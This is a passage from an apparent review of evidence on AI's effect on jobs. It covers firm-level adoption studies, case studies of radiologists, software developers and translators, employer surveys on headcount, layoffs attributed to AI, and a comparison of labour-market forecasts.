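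Stevens estimates that the firms most reliant on freelancers spent 3 cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance spending, though dividing the change in AI spending by the change in freelance spending gives about 5 cents. The next most reliant firms spent 30 cents more. These figures leave out the time employees spend using AI and spending on suppliers such as Google and Microsoft, so they are not the full cost of replacing a freelancer. Firms that happened to buy an unusually large amount of freelance work in early 2022 would also have cut back without AI. Stevens notes that the most reliant firms' spending was already out of line in late 2021.

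The two Ramp studies can both be right, because freelancers do not appear in a firm's staff numbers, so a company can hire employees while it stops commissioning outside work. Freelance projects are also easy to separate from the rest of a firm's work, which makes them the kind of weak bundle that Garicano, Li and Wu expect AI to take over first. Both studies are limited because Ramp's customers are not a representative sample and lean towards technology firms.

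### Total job adverts

Federal Reserve economists Liu and Webber (2026) studied a much wider group of firms in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, using online job adverts from about a million US firms between September 2023 and November 2025. They measured adoption by the share of a firm's earlier adverts that required AI skills, and found that firms with a higher share did not go on to post fewer jobs.

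Liu and Webber's largest estimate for all firms implies that a firm whose adverts all required AI skills would post about 8 percent more jobs than one with no such adverts. The average share of adverts requiring AI skills was only 1.6 percent, so the implied effect on total adverts is about 0.13 percent. They treat this as zero and do not claim that AI caused it. They also found no fall in adverts in industries where more businesses said they used AI. They counted all adverts together, so replacing ten junior vacancies with ten senior ones would not change a firm's total.

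*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that adopting AI did not reduce total employment at European firms. Adoption raised their labour productivity by 4 percent.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Country and end of data | What counts as adoption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | US, March 2025 | Advertising for someone to integrate AI | Juniors down 9%, no break in senior growth |
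| Humlum and Vestergaard | Denmark, December 2024 | Using a chatbot, or working where the employer encourages it | No effect on pay, hours or early-career jobs |
| Kharazian and colleagues | US, February 2026 | Paying for AI three months in a row | Staff up 10% at the heaviest spenders, no change at others |
| Stevens | US, third quarter of 2025 | Paying OpenAI or Anthropic | Less freelance work |
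| Liu and Webber | US, November 2025 | Requiring AI skills in adverts | No fall in total adverts |

The studies disagree most about junior staff in the United States, where Hosseini and Lichtinger found a fall of 9 percent and the study of Ramp data found a rise of 12 percent. Both used Revelio's records and counted the same two lowest ranks as junior, so the staffing data cannot explain the difference. But Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters were about 20 times as large as the heavy spenders in the Ramp data. Ramp's lighter spenders, which averaged 193 employees, were closer in size to Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters. Entry-level workers' share of their staff fell by about half a percentage point after adoption, a much smaller change than Hosseini and Lichtinger's estimate but in the same direction. A growing start-up may need more people of every rank, while an established firm with steady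 demand may be able to do without some of its juniors.

How a study measures adoption also matters. A firm that recruits a specialist to rebuild its work around AI has gone further than one that encourages staff to use a chatbot. This may partly explain why the US adopters cut junior hiring and the Danish ones did not, but Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect where employers combined encouragement with training and their own chatbot. National differences probably explain less than one might expect, since Danish firms can hire and dismiss people about as easily as American ones.

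Much of the evidence also predates AI agents that can complete a whole piece of work alone. The Danish records end when OpenAI's main chat model was GPT-4o, whose work on GDPval rarely matched a professional's. In 2024, employers could use AI to help analysts draft reports faster, but could rarely delegate a whole report to it. The Ramp staffing data run to February 2026 and cover spending on coding agents, but they come from firms that were growing anyway.

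## Three occupations: radiologists, software developers and translators

AI can now do much of the core task in radiology, software development and translation, yet people in the three occupations have fared very differently. The United States has more radiologists than it had in 2016, and they earn more. It is still adding software developers, but more slowly than before ChatGPT. Translators have lost jobs and pay. These differences depend on how each kind of work is organised, so studies that pool many occupations or firms can't explain them.

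### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton advised against training more radiologists because he expected AI to outperform them soon. Within a year, AI did so on one narrow test. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, which detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed 1,614 AI medical devices, 76 percent of them for radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Chicago Booth Review gives a lower count because it uses the American College of Radiology's shorter catalogue.

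Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. According to the American College of Radiology, the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023, and the number of scans grew faster. A Yale study found slower growth of about 12 percent from 2010 to 2022, which raised the number of radiologists per 100,000 Americans only from 11.1 to 11.5 (Radiology Business, *Radiologist pipeline barely keeping pace with population growth*). Radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025, 9 percent more than the year before, and in May 2026 there were 7,469 open posts, about a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). Quiroz-Gutierrez also notes that Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis.

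Even within image analysis, most products do one narrow task, such as looking for lung nodules in a chest scan. Mousa reports that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 percent of the models but only a minority of scans. Developers usually train the models on clear images with an agreed diagnosis and leave out blurry, dark or oddly angled ones, so the models are weakest on the cases that are hardest for doctors. Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital whose data the developers did not use. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

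An accurate tool can still add work, because a radiologist has to check everything it flags. Curtis Langlotz, who directs a Stanford centre for AI in medical imaging, makes this point in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026). Suppose ten scans in 1,000 show a disease, and a tool catches nine of them but also flags 5 percent of the healthy scans. The radiologist must then confirm nine real cases and dismiss about 50 false alarms. Newer products are designed to do more of the work. In June 2026 Aidoc announced that its First Read tool, which drafts chest X-ray reports, had received a "breakthrough" designation from the FDA, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation speeds up the FDA's review but does not allow the company to sell the tool.

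A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36 percent of their time interpreting images and the rest on supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and reviewing orders. If AI did all the interpreting and nothing else changed, the hospitals would need about a third fewer radiologists. One reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work from home and do little except interpret images. Other tasks protect their jobs much less.

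Higher demand could make up for a loss of that size. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images, and within a year radiologists' productivity at Vancouver General Hospital rose by 27 percent for ordinary X-rays and 98 percent for CT scans. No radiologists lost their jobs. In the United States, the number of scans per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008. The same increase today would roughly offset the loss of all interpreting work, since 1.6 times the remaining 64 percent of the work is about 102 percent of the current total. Insurers pay for most scans, so demand responded mainly to shorter waits. Scanners were also getting faster.

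The current shortage has less to do with AI than with other factors. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the growth in health care partly to an ageing population and wider insurance coverage. ACR reports that the share of radiologists leaving the workforce each year rose from 1.1 percent in 2014 to 2.5 percent in 2022. It expects 20.9 percent more radiologists by 2055 and 17 to 25 percent more scans, depending on the type, so the shortage would neither ease nor worsen. That comparison assumes that the number of scans per radiologist stays constant, but AI might change it.

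Law, insurance and payment rules also keep radiologists in their jobs. The FDA treats imaging software as either assistive, meaning a physician must read the scan and sign, or autonomous. Makers of assistive tools only have to match products already on the market, while makers of autonomous tools must show that the software rejects any scan it cannot handle. Malpractice insurers often exclude diagnoses made by software alone, and one sells policies with an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Medicare and Medicaid, the US public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

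Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks these rules are what stops hospitals from replacing radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* quotes him as saying, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," but disputes the claim. His remark matters because he employs radiologists and doesn't work for an AI company. But evidence that the tools help patients is thin. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that MIT researchers found registered trials that follow patients forward in time for only 0.3 percent of the cleared radiology tools.

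An earlier generation of software shows why that gap matters. The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, and Medicare began paying radiologists $7 extra to use it. By 2010, radiologists used it on about 74 percent of US mammograms. A study of 430,000 mammograms at 43 clinics found that the clinics using it did 20 percent more biopsies but found no more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018. The Swedish screening trial showed that today's systems are much better, but a radiologist still looked at every scan in that trial.

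According to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026), the company Vara received a European certification in September 2026 that allows its software to report normal breast screens in 32 countries with no radiologist reviewing them. The great majority of screening mammograms are normal, so this could remove most of radiologists' reading in breast screening. Screening programmes still have to decide whether to adopt the software.

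### Software developers

Software development is the better test of whether AI displaces skilled workers, because writing code is among the professional tasks that AI does best and the work requires no licence. In 2026 engineers had AI rewrite whole programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how one engineer supervising Claude converted Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another in 11 days. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). One engineer did most of the work with a team's support, spent about $120,000 on AI, and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

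The rewrites are clear cases of task displacement, but unusually favourable ones. The old program defines what the new one should do, so engineers can run the same tests on both and immediately see where they differ, whereas a team designing a new product has nothing to compare it with.

Whether such a project displaces jobs depends on whether anyone would have paid for it without AI. Suppose a developer costs $200,000 a year. A team of six working for 18 months would cost $1.8 million, while one engineer working for three and a half months, plus the AI bill, would cost about $180,000, excluding the supporting team's time. If the company had planned to pay the higher price, AI has eliminated most of the team's work. If it would never have approved the project at that price, AI has created work for one engineer without displacing the other five.

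Employment figures show a slowdown but no collapse. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) defined "coders" using a government rating of how important programming is in each occupation. They tracked this group, which makes up about 3.7 percent of US employment, in the Current Population Survey. Before ChatGPT, coder employment grew by about 4.8 percent a year, compared with 1.3 percent for all private employment. Afterwards, growth was 3.9 percentage points lower, and it stopped in the industries that employ the most coders.

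Those industries might have slowed for reasons unrelated to AI, so Crane and Soto calculated how fast coder employment would have grown if it had kept pace with other jobs in the same industries. Suppose 60 percent of coders work in an industry where other jobs grow by 5 percent, and 40 percent work in one where they do not grow. Coder employment should then rise by 3 percent. If it rises by only 1 percent, something specific to coders accounts for the other 2 points. With this adjustment, growth in coder employment was still about 3 points a year lower after ChatGPT, which adds up to roughly 9 percent fewer coders after three years than there would otherwise have been.

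The method shows that something affected coders in particular, but it can't identify AI as the cause. The same pattern would appear if firms had hired too many programmers during the pandemic, or had cut new software projects when interest rates rose. Coder employment was also still fairly close to its 2016–2019 growth trend, so part of the slowdown may be a return to normal after unusually fast growth. Crane and Soto add that displaced coders may have found other work, and that the tasks within coding jobs may be changing.

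Demand for software developers looks healthier recently. Adverts for them grew faster than those for other occupations over the previous year, according to data that the job site Indeed published in July 2026 and SIEPR cites. They were probably recovering from a low level, since adverts for the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen sharply in 2022. The youngest developers, who bore the losses in the payroll records, may gain little from the recovery.

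Freelance clients seem to have changed which programming work they buy. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a joint study by OpenAI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, compares job posts in the first halves of 2025 and 2026. It finds that web development's share of all posts fell by 2 percentage points and that of small scripts by 0.35, while mobile development's share rose by 2.3 points and software testing's by 0.6. The combined share of these four categories rose slightly. The number of posts in them could still have fallen, however, and the total number of posts on Upwork did fall between 2023 and 2025.

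In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue that software engineering is the best place to look for mass replacement, because AI is most capable there, and that it has not happened. Employment data support their claim about the past. The same data are weaker support for their forecast, because most of the period covered came before engineers could delegate an entire program to AI.

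Students are less confident. US undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12 percent in autumn 2026 and by 18 percent over two years, while graduate enrolment fell by 27 percent over the same two years, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Radiology kept training new specialists after Hinton advised it to stop, and its shortage would now be worse if it had followed his advice. Students who avoid computer science in 2026 would mostly have graduated around 2030, and nobody knows how many developers employers will want then. The fall in enrolment will also make later statistics harder to interpret, because a drop in the number of young developers could result from fewer graduates as well as fewer openings.

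### Translators

Translators have had usable machine translation for longer than radiologists and software developers have had usable AI, so their case offers the longest record. Google Translate appeared in 2006 and became a phone app in 2010. Llanos-Paredes and Frey, of the University of Oxford, compared 695 local labour markets in the United States and found that translator employment did worse after 2010 in places where people used Google Translate more. Places with heavy use might differ in other ways, such as having more immigrants, so the researchers also used an instrumental variable, a statistical method that isolates differences in use that have an outside cause, and checked cases where the tool should have had no effect. Demand for foreign-language skills, including Spanish and Chinese, also fell in other jobs.

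In an essay for the Convoco forum, Frey estimates that about 28,000 more translator jobs would have been created between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. US translation companies' revenue grew by about 10 percent, from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, while consumer prices rose by about 18 percent. If the revenue figures are not adjusted for inflation, revenue fell in real terms.

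People translate far more text than they did in 2010, but most of the extra translation is free and involves no translator. When demand is elastic, lower prices can protect employment because people buy more and each extra unit still needs some human work. Once a machine can produce the extra units alone, demand can grow enormously without creating any jobs.

In June 2024, Michigan Public reported that "the great AI massacre of translator jobs has not arrived". By June 2026, translators' share of US employment was almost 20 percent below its peak, and their typical pay had fallen consistently below the average for the whole economy for the first time, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*. These figures cover employees only.

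Freelance translators have probably lost more. Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs*, followed workers on a large freelance platform from May 2022 to October 2023 and compared those in affected fields with others. After ChatGPT appeared, translators completed 9 percent fewer jobs and earned 29.7 percent less. Earnings fell more than the number of jobs, which implies that jobs became smaller or cheaper. Smaller jobs seem more likely, since *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that translators' earnings on such platforms fell without significant changes in price. Web developers on the same platform got more work and earned more.

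Later studies of freelance platforms found similar results. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises two of them. Teutloff and colleagues found that demand for writing and translation fell most for short jobs, and Demirci and colleagues found that posts for writing and coding work that AI could automate fell by 21 percent relative to manual work. The Financial Times cites an Oxford index in which new translation projects on the main platforms fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT. The index has no comparison group, so this fall includes any general decline in freelance work.

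Translators who kept their work now often correct machine drafts, because many agencies have stopped paying freelancers to translate from scratch. The industry calls this post-editing. A subtitler who translates from English to Czech told the newspaper that one agency's rate fell from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video. To earn the same amount per hour, the subtitler would have to work more than three times as fast. Mark Rawson, a translator in Taiwan, said that checking properly means reading both texts closely and is two or three times harder than translating. Experienced translators are refusing the work, less skilled people are taking it, and more companies are beginning to publish machine translations unchecked.

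These accounts come from a few translators whom a journalist interviewed for a book, but other research supports parts of them. Qiao and colleagues also found that experienced translators were more likely than newcomers to leave the platform. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026), another interview study, found that translators attribute their increasingly precarious work to market forces and decisions from above, as well as to the tools.

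The Financial Times contrasts translators with developers in terms similar to Autor and Thompson's model. AI took over the laborious part of programming and left developers the problem-solving, whereas in translation it took over the problem of how to convey meaning and left translators the checking. The model correctly predicts lower pay for translators, but it also predicts that an occupation will grow when it loses its expert tasks, because more people can then do it. Translation shrank, probably because machines took over so much of the total work. Rawson's account also suggests that good checking still takes expertise and that agencies have stopped paying for it.

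### Why the outcomes differ

| | Radiologists | Software developers | Translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can employers split off the core task? | Partly, since reading took 36% of hospital radiologists' time | Partly, since someone must decide what to build | Often, since a client sends a text and gets a text back |
| Demand as output gets cheaper | Scans have grown faster than radiologists | Adverts recovering, long-run growth unclear | Mostly met by machines |
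| Who answers for errors? | The physician who signs, and the insurer | Usually the company | Usually the agency or client |
| Licence | Required | None | None for most work |
| Jobs | Up 17.3%, 2014–2023 | Growing about 3 points a year more slowly | Share of employment down almost 20% from peak |

Licensing can't be the whole explanation, because developers need no licence and their numbers are still growing. The outcomes fit better with how easily employers can separate the automated task from the rest of the job. An agency can send a subtitle file to a machine without reorganising its work, but a developer who stops typing code still has to find out what users need. Responsibility matters most where errors are serious. A clumsy subtitle does an agency little harm, while missed diagnoses are one reason insurers refuse to cover software that reads scans without a radiologist.

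Three cases can't show which of these factors matters most, because radiologists are better protected than translators on all of them. Demand for radiologists also grew for reasons unrelated to AI, so radiology does not show that cheaper reading of scans creates jobs. Occupations that became well known because a forecast failed or workers suffered are not a fair sample of skilled work.

The three occupations may also be at different stages of the same process. Qiao and colleagues propose that AI at first helps freelancers by making them faster, but that past an inflection point each further improvement hurts them because AI takes over more of the market. Of the 13 kinds of freelance work they studied, some gained after ChatGPT and lost after GPT-4, and none did the reverse. This evidence covers only two releases, four months apart, but web development, which gained in 2023, has since lost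 share on Upwork. If Qiao and colleagues are right, the growth in developer jobs is weak evidence that developers will avoid the translators' decline.

Comparing breast screening in Europe and the United States could show more clearly how far regulation has protected radiologists' jobs. European rules now allow software to report normal scans without a radiologist, while Medicare in the United States still pays only if a physician reads them. If European screening programmes adopt the software and begin to employ fewer radiologists than similar American ones, much of the protection came from the rules.

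## What employers report and what forecasters expect

Employers know why they cut a job or left it empty, but payroll records do not show the reason. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, about nine in ten said that AI had not changed the size of their workforce. Executives in the United States and Britain expected AI to remove a little over 1 percent of jobs at their firms over the next three years. Some forecasters expect losses many times as large.

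### How many firms use AI

Estimates of AI use range from about 20 percent to over 80 percent, mainly because researchers count different things. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three US surveys from late 2025. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses one of them, the Census Bureau's, in more detail. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) cites the highest figure, from the consulting firm McKinsey.

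| Survey | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that recently used AI in any business function | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Workers whose firm recently used AI | 32% |
| Household survey | Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Atlanta Fed survey of executives | Workers whose firm uses language models | 54% |
| Atlanta Fed survey of executives | Workers whose firm uses any AI | 78% |
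| McKinsey | Organisations that use AI in at least one function | 88% |

Weighting firms by employment matters because only 0.9 percent of US firms have 250 or more employees, but they employ 56 percent of workers. If 40 percent of these large firms and 18 percent of the others use AI, then 18 percent of all firms use it, but 30 percent of workers are at a firm that does.

Allen thinks differences in sampling and weighting are the biggest reason the surveys disagree. But in the Census Bureau's data, weighting by employment raises the figure only from 18 to 32 percent, which closes less than a quarter of the gap to 78 percent. Differences in the questions probably explain much of the rest. The Census Bureau asks about the previous two weeks, and about a tenth of respondents say they do not know. The Atlanta Fed gives executives a list that includes robotics and older kinds of machine learning,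 and counts a firm as a user if they tick any item. Allen adds that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

The Census figures are the best guide to the share of businesses using AI, though only about 10 percent of the firms contacted answered the detailed questions. The share stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It had risen to 25 percent by early December, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

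Most firms that use AI do not use it much. Of the adopters in the Census data, 57 percent use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' surveys use it for about 1.5 hours a week. In *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of US firms expected to spend no more than $200 per employee on AI in 2026, while the top tenth expected to spend at least $2,800. A firm counts as an adopter even if only its marketing team uses a chatbot to draft emails, and such limited use gives it little reason to dismiss an analyst.

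### What employers say about headcount

Only 2 percent of firms in the Census survey reported that AI had reduced their employment, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Two thirds of the firms using AI said it only helped people with their tasks. Of those that had replaced tasks with AI, 71 percent had replaced only a small number. Reported job cuts were more common at firms that used AI in many functions and spent more on changing their operations. After the researchers allowed for those two factors, workers' own use of AI for their tasks had no clear link to cuts. This fits the findings that junior employment fell at US firms that recruited specialists to build AI into their work, but did not fall any faster than elsewhere at Danish workplaces that merely encouraged chatbots.

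Yotzov and colleagues asked executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, executives reported that AI had almost no effect on employment over the previous three years. For the next three years, 63 percent expected no effect, 18 percent expected a cut of less than 5 percent, and 8 percent expected a larger one. On average, they expected employment to fall by 0.7 percent, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. British firms expected a fall of 1.4 percent and American firms 1.2 percent.

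These averages depend on the researchers' decision to count every cut of more than 5 percent as 7.5 percent. If the 8 percent of firms expecting large cuts expected an average cut of 20 percent, the overall expected fall would be about 1.7 percent instead of 0.7. Expectations are also becoming more negative. British executives had expected a fall of only 0.8 percent when they answered the same question in early 2025. US employees, however, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

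Executives do not expect job cuts to fall mainly on professionals. In the United Kingdom, they expect the largest cuts in shops, wholesalers, hotels and restaurants. Barrero and colleagues asked US firms in March 2026 how AI would affect their hiring over the next 12 months. The firms expected to need 0.8 percent fewer workers with degrees and 1.1 percent fewer without, a small difference.

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 734 finance executives near the end of 2025. Their answers imply that AI will remove about 502,000 US jobs in 2026 (margin of error 262,000 to 741,000), less than 0.4 percent of the total. About three quarters of those jobs are in finance and high-skill services. But the executives mostly expected to cut routine clerical work, such as data entry, and to employ a larger share of engineers,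 data analysts and scientists. A bank may therefore lose many jobs to AI while its analysts keep theirs. Large firms expected to cut staff and small firms to add some.

Barrero and colleagues think such surveys make AI's effect look worse than it will be, because they leave out jobs at firms that do not exist yet and the extra demand that higher incomes would create. But the answers may also be too mild, because most of the executives answered around the turn of 2026, and OpenAI's models improved considerably on GDPval in the months that followed.

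### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies hire to help dismissed staff find work, keeps a similar tally. Its total since 2023 reached 214,218 by the end of November 2026, including 142,393 in 2026, according to the CFi.CN news item *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

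These numbers are a small fraction of all US layoffs. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026, about 1 percent of everyone on a payroll. At that rate, layoffs would total about 67 million over the 42 months that Goldman covers, and AI would account for about 0.3 percent of them. Even in May 2026, the record month, employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts, or about 2.4 percent of a typical month's layoffs.

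AI's share looks much larger among announced cuts. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counts 692,510 announced cuts from January to November 2026, and companies blamed AI for 21 percent of them. But announced cuts equal only about 4 percent of all layoffs over that period. The rest include layoffs by restaurants that close and builders that let a crew go, which seldom make the news. The 21 percent therefore reflects how companies that publicise their layoffs explain them. Announced cuts also fell by 41 percent from the same months of 2025, so the AI share rose partly because companies attributed fewer cuts to other reasons.

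Companies have several reasons to blame AI for job cuts that have other causes. SIEPR's researchers think some firms are correcting for hiring too many people during the pandemic, while others want to free up cash to invest in AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, said in April that the money for these jobs is going to AI whether or not AI is taking over the work. A software company that dismisses 500 people to pay for data centres can truthfully blame AI, though AI does none of their work. Presenting a cut as modernisation may also please investors more than admitting to weak sales.

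Cuts blamed on AI fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October, then rose to 20,992 in November. AI did not become less capable between May and October, which suggests that whether employers blame AI for cuts depends on more than what it can do. A few large announcements can move the total, and some concern plans that take years. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030. That plan concerns making and moving goods, so it is weak evidence about jobs built on analysis. According to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), which reprints an article from The Hill, the companies citing AI that month included consumer goods makers and insurers as well as technology firms.

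The same tallies miss jobs that firms leave unfilled. Goldman counts a job only if a company announces layoffs and names AI as the reason, so it leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, British firms that expected AI to reduce their workforce expected about two thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people. If US firms had behaved the same way and the rest of the reduction came from layoffs, 208,000 layoffs would imply roughly 416,000 fewer hires. This estimate is only a rough illustration because it applies British expectations to American events.

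Hires that employers don't make because of AI are hard to see in national figures. US employers hired 5.4 million people in September 2026, so even 20,000 fewer hires a month would lower the total by less than half a percent. Goldman uses a model to try to capture the whole effect. In June it estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects, about twice the average monthly number of layoffs in its own count.

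### What forecasters expect

| Forecast | Date | Horizon | Expected effect | Forecaster's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | May 2025 | 1 to 5 years | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone, unemployment of 10–20% | Runs Anthropic, which sells AI |
| One of Anthropic's three scenarios | September 2026 | 4 years | One in five white-collar jobs lost | Sells AI |
| McKinsey Global Institute | October 2026 | 2035 | 6 to 16 million US workers may need to change occupation | Advises companies on using AI |
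| Joseph Briggs, Goldman Sachs | October 2026 | About 10 years | Up to 9% of US workers displaced | Works for an investment bank |
| US executives, in Yotzov and colleagues' survey | November 2025 | 3 years | Employment at their firms down 1.2% | Predict their own decisions |

The numbers measure different things. Amodei and the Anthropic scenario describe jobs that disappear, while Briggs and McKinsey describe people who have to change jobs, most of whom could find other work. Anthropic's figure also comes from a scenario, not a prediction.

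Some of the forecasts are closer than they look when converted to annual figures. Briggs's 9 percent is about 15 million workers over a decade, or 1.5 million a year. In the Anthropic scenario, a fifth of the 31.9 million white-collar jobs counted by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US is 6.4 million, or 1.6 million a year for four years. A broader definition of white-collar work would make that scenario far more severe than Goldman's forecast.

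In July 2026 a group of economists and technology leaders warned that AI could bring "large-scale job displacement" and urged governments, companies and the public to prepare for a deep effect on the economy (Bramwell, 2026, *Economists, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Bring 'Large-Scale Job Displacement'*). Because economists joined the warning, it is harder to dismiss as marketing by people who sell AI. But it is a judgement about risk, and the actual losses could be small or large.

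In its November 2026 outlook, Goldman expects one more year of little hiring and little firing, with AI displacing more people after that. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the reasoning, which comes from a note by Briggs, in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew, but it dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and did not recover. In 25 occupations that earlier technology disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage point rise in national unemployment.

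Timing would matter greatly to the people affected. If 15 million workers were displaced evenly over ten years, 125,000 would lose their jobs each month, equal to about 8 percent of the layoffs US employers already make. If half of them lost their jobs during a two-year recession, the monthly figure would be about 310,000, at a time when few firms were hiring.

Goldman's argument has two weaknesses. Its evidence comes from routine jobs, and nobody has observed what happens to analysts or programmers in a recession when a machine can do much of their work. It is also difficult to disprove, because Goldman predicts few layoffs while the economy grows and does not expect a recession in 2027.

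In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Guy Berger (2026) is reasonably confident that AI will not cause lasting mass unemployment, but expects declining wages and costly moves for many workers. Berger expects more upheaval within occupations than between them, over years and probably decades, with sudden changes in particular roles. Berger also advises readers not to trust confident predictions about the labour market, including those in the essay.

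### Why the forecasts differ

Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade, but changed position largely because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics. In a debate Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 percent chance that explosive acceleration would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. These forecasts cover what AI will be able to do and don't estimate how many people will have jobs.

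Forecasters also disagree about how fast employers will put AI's capabilities to use. The political writer Richard Hanania, whom Lichtenberg quotes, argues that managers keep staff for reasons unrelated to output, such as having "someone to share blame with if things go wrong". The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to do more checking and supervision around a shrinking core of tasks. Both give reasons for delay, but a competitor that operated without the extra staff could force other firms to follow.

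Demand gets less attention than it should. Berger points out that people who predict both very fast growth and mass unemployment rarely explain who would use all the extra output, or for what. Briggs assumes that AI eventually raises productivity by 15 percent. If customers bought 15 percent more of everything, firms would need as many workers as before, though not the same ones. If they bought no more, firms would need 13 percent fewer.

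New work is the hardest part to predict, because nobody can list jobs that do not exist yet. The clearest example so far is in construction, where Goldman estimates that employment linked to data centres has grown by 319,000 more than the general trend since 2022. These jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few displaced analysts could take them without retraining, for example as electricians.

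Modest disagreements about the assumptions behind a forecast can multiply into a large disagreement about job losses. Suppose one forecaster thinks that AI will be able to do 40 percent of the work in a profession, that firms employing 75 percent of its members will use it fully within the forecast period, and that half of the labour saved will turn into lost jobs. The profession then loses 15 percent of its jobs. Another forecaster who puts the three figures at 30, 25 and 25 percent expects a loss of about 2 percent. Their forecasts differ by a factor of eight, although no single assumption differs by more than a factor of three.

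### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasts of what machines could do have held up better than forecasts of what would happen to jobs. The best-known example is Hinton's forecast about radiology. Accounting is another, since the occupation is growing despite Frey and Osborne's high estimate of its automation risk.

In October 2026, about a year and a half into Amodei's one-to-five-year period, US unemployment was 4.1 percent, far below the 10 to 20 percent he predicted. The closest match to his entry-level forecast is the 19 percent shortfall among the youngest workers in exposed occupations, and AI may explain only part of it. His forecast could still come true by May 2030, but job losses would have to accelerate greatly.

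Goldman's economists did better with a more cautious forecast. In October 2025 they predicted modest job growth alongside strong economic growth and said the full effect of AI might not appear until a recession. Hiring was weak in 2026 and layoffs stayed low. Their estimate of the share of workers AI will eventually displace rose from 6–7 percent in August 2025 to 9 percent in 2026, although they still assumed a 15 percent productivity gain.

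Reassurance can age badly too, as it did for translators, who seemed in mid-2024 to have escaped mass losses.

Employers' own forecasts have a mixed record. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives' one-year predictions of their total employment closely matched the outcomes. Nobody can yet check their three-year predictions about AI, and firms have recently underestimated how quickly they would adopt it. The share of US businesses using AI in late 2026 was 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier. If executives have also underestimated how much work they will hand to AI, their expected cut of 1.2 percent is too small.
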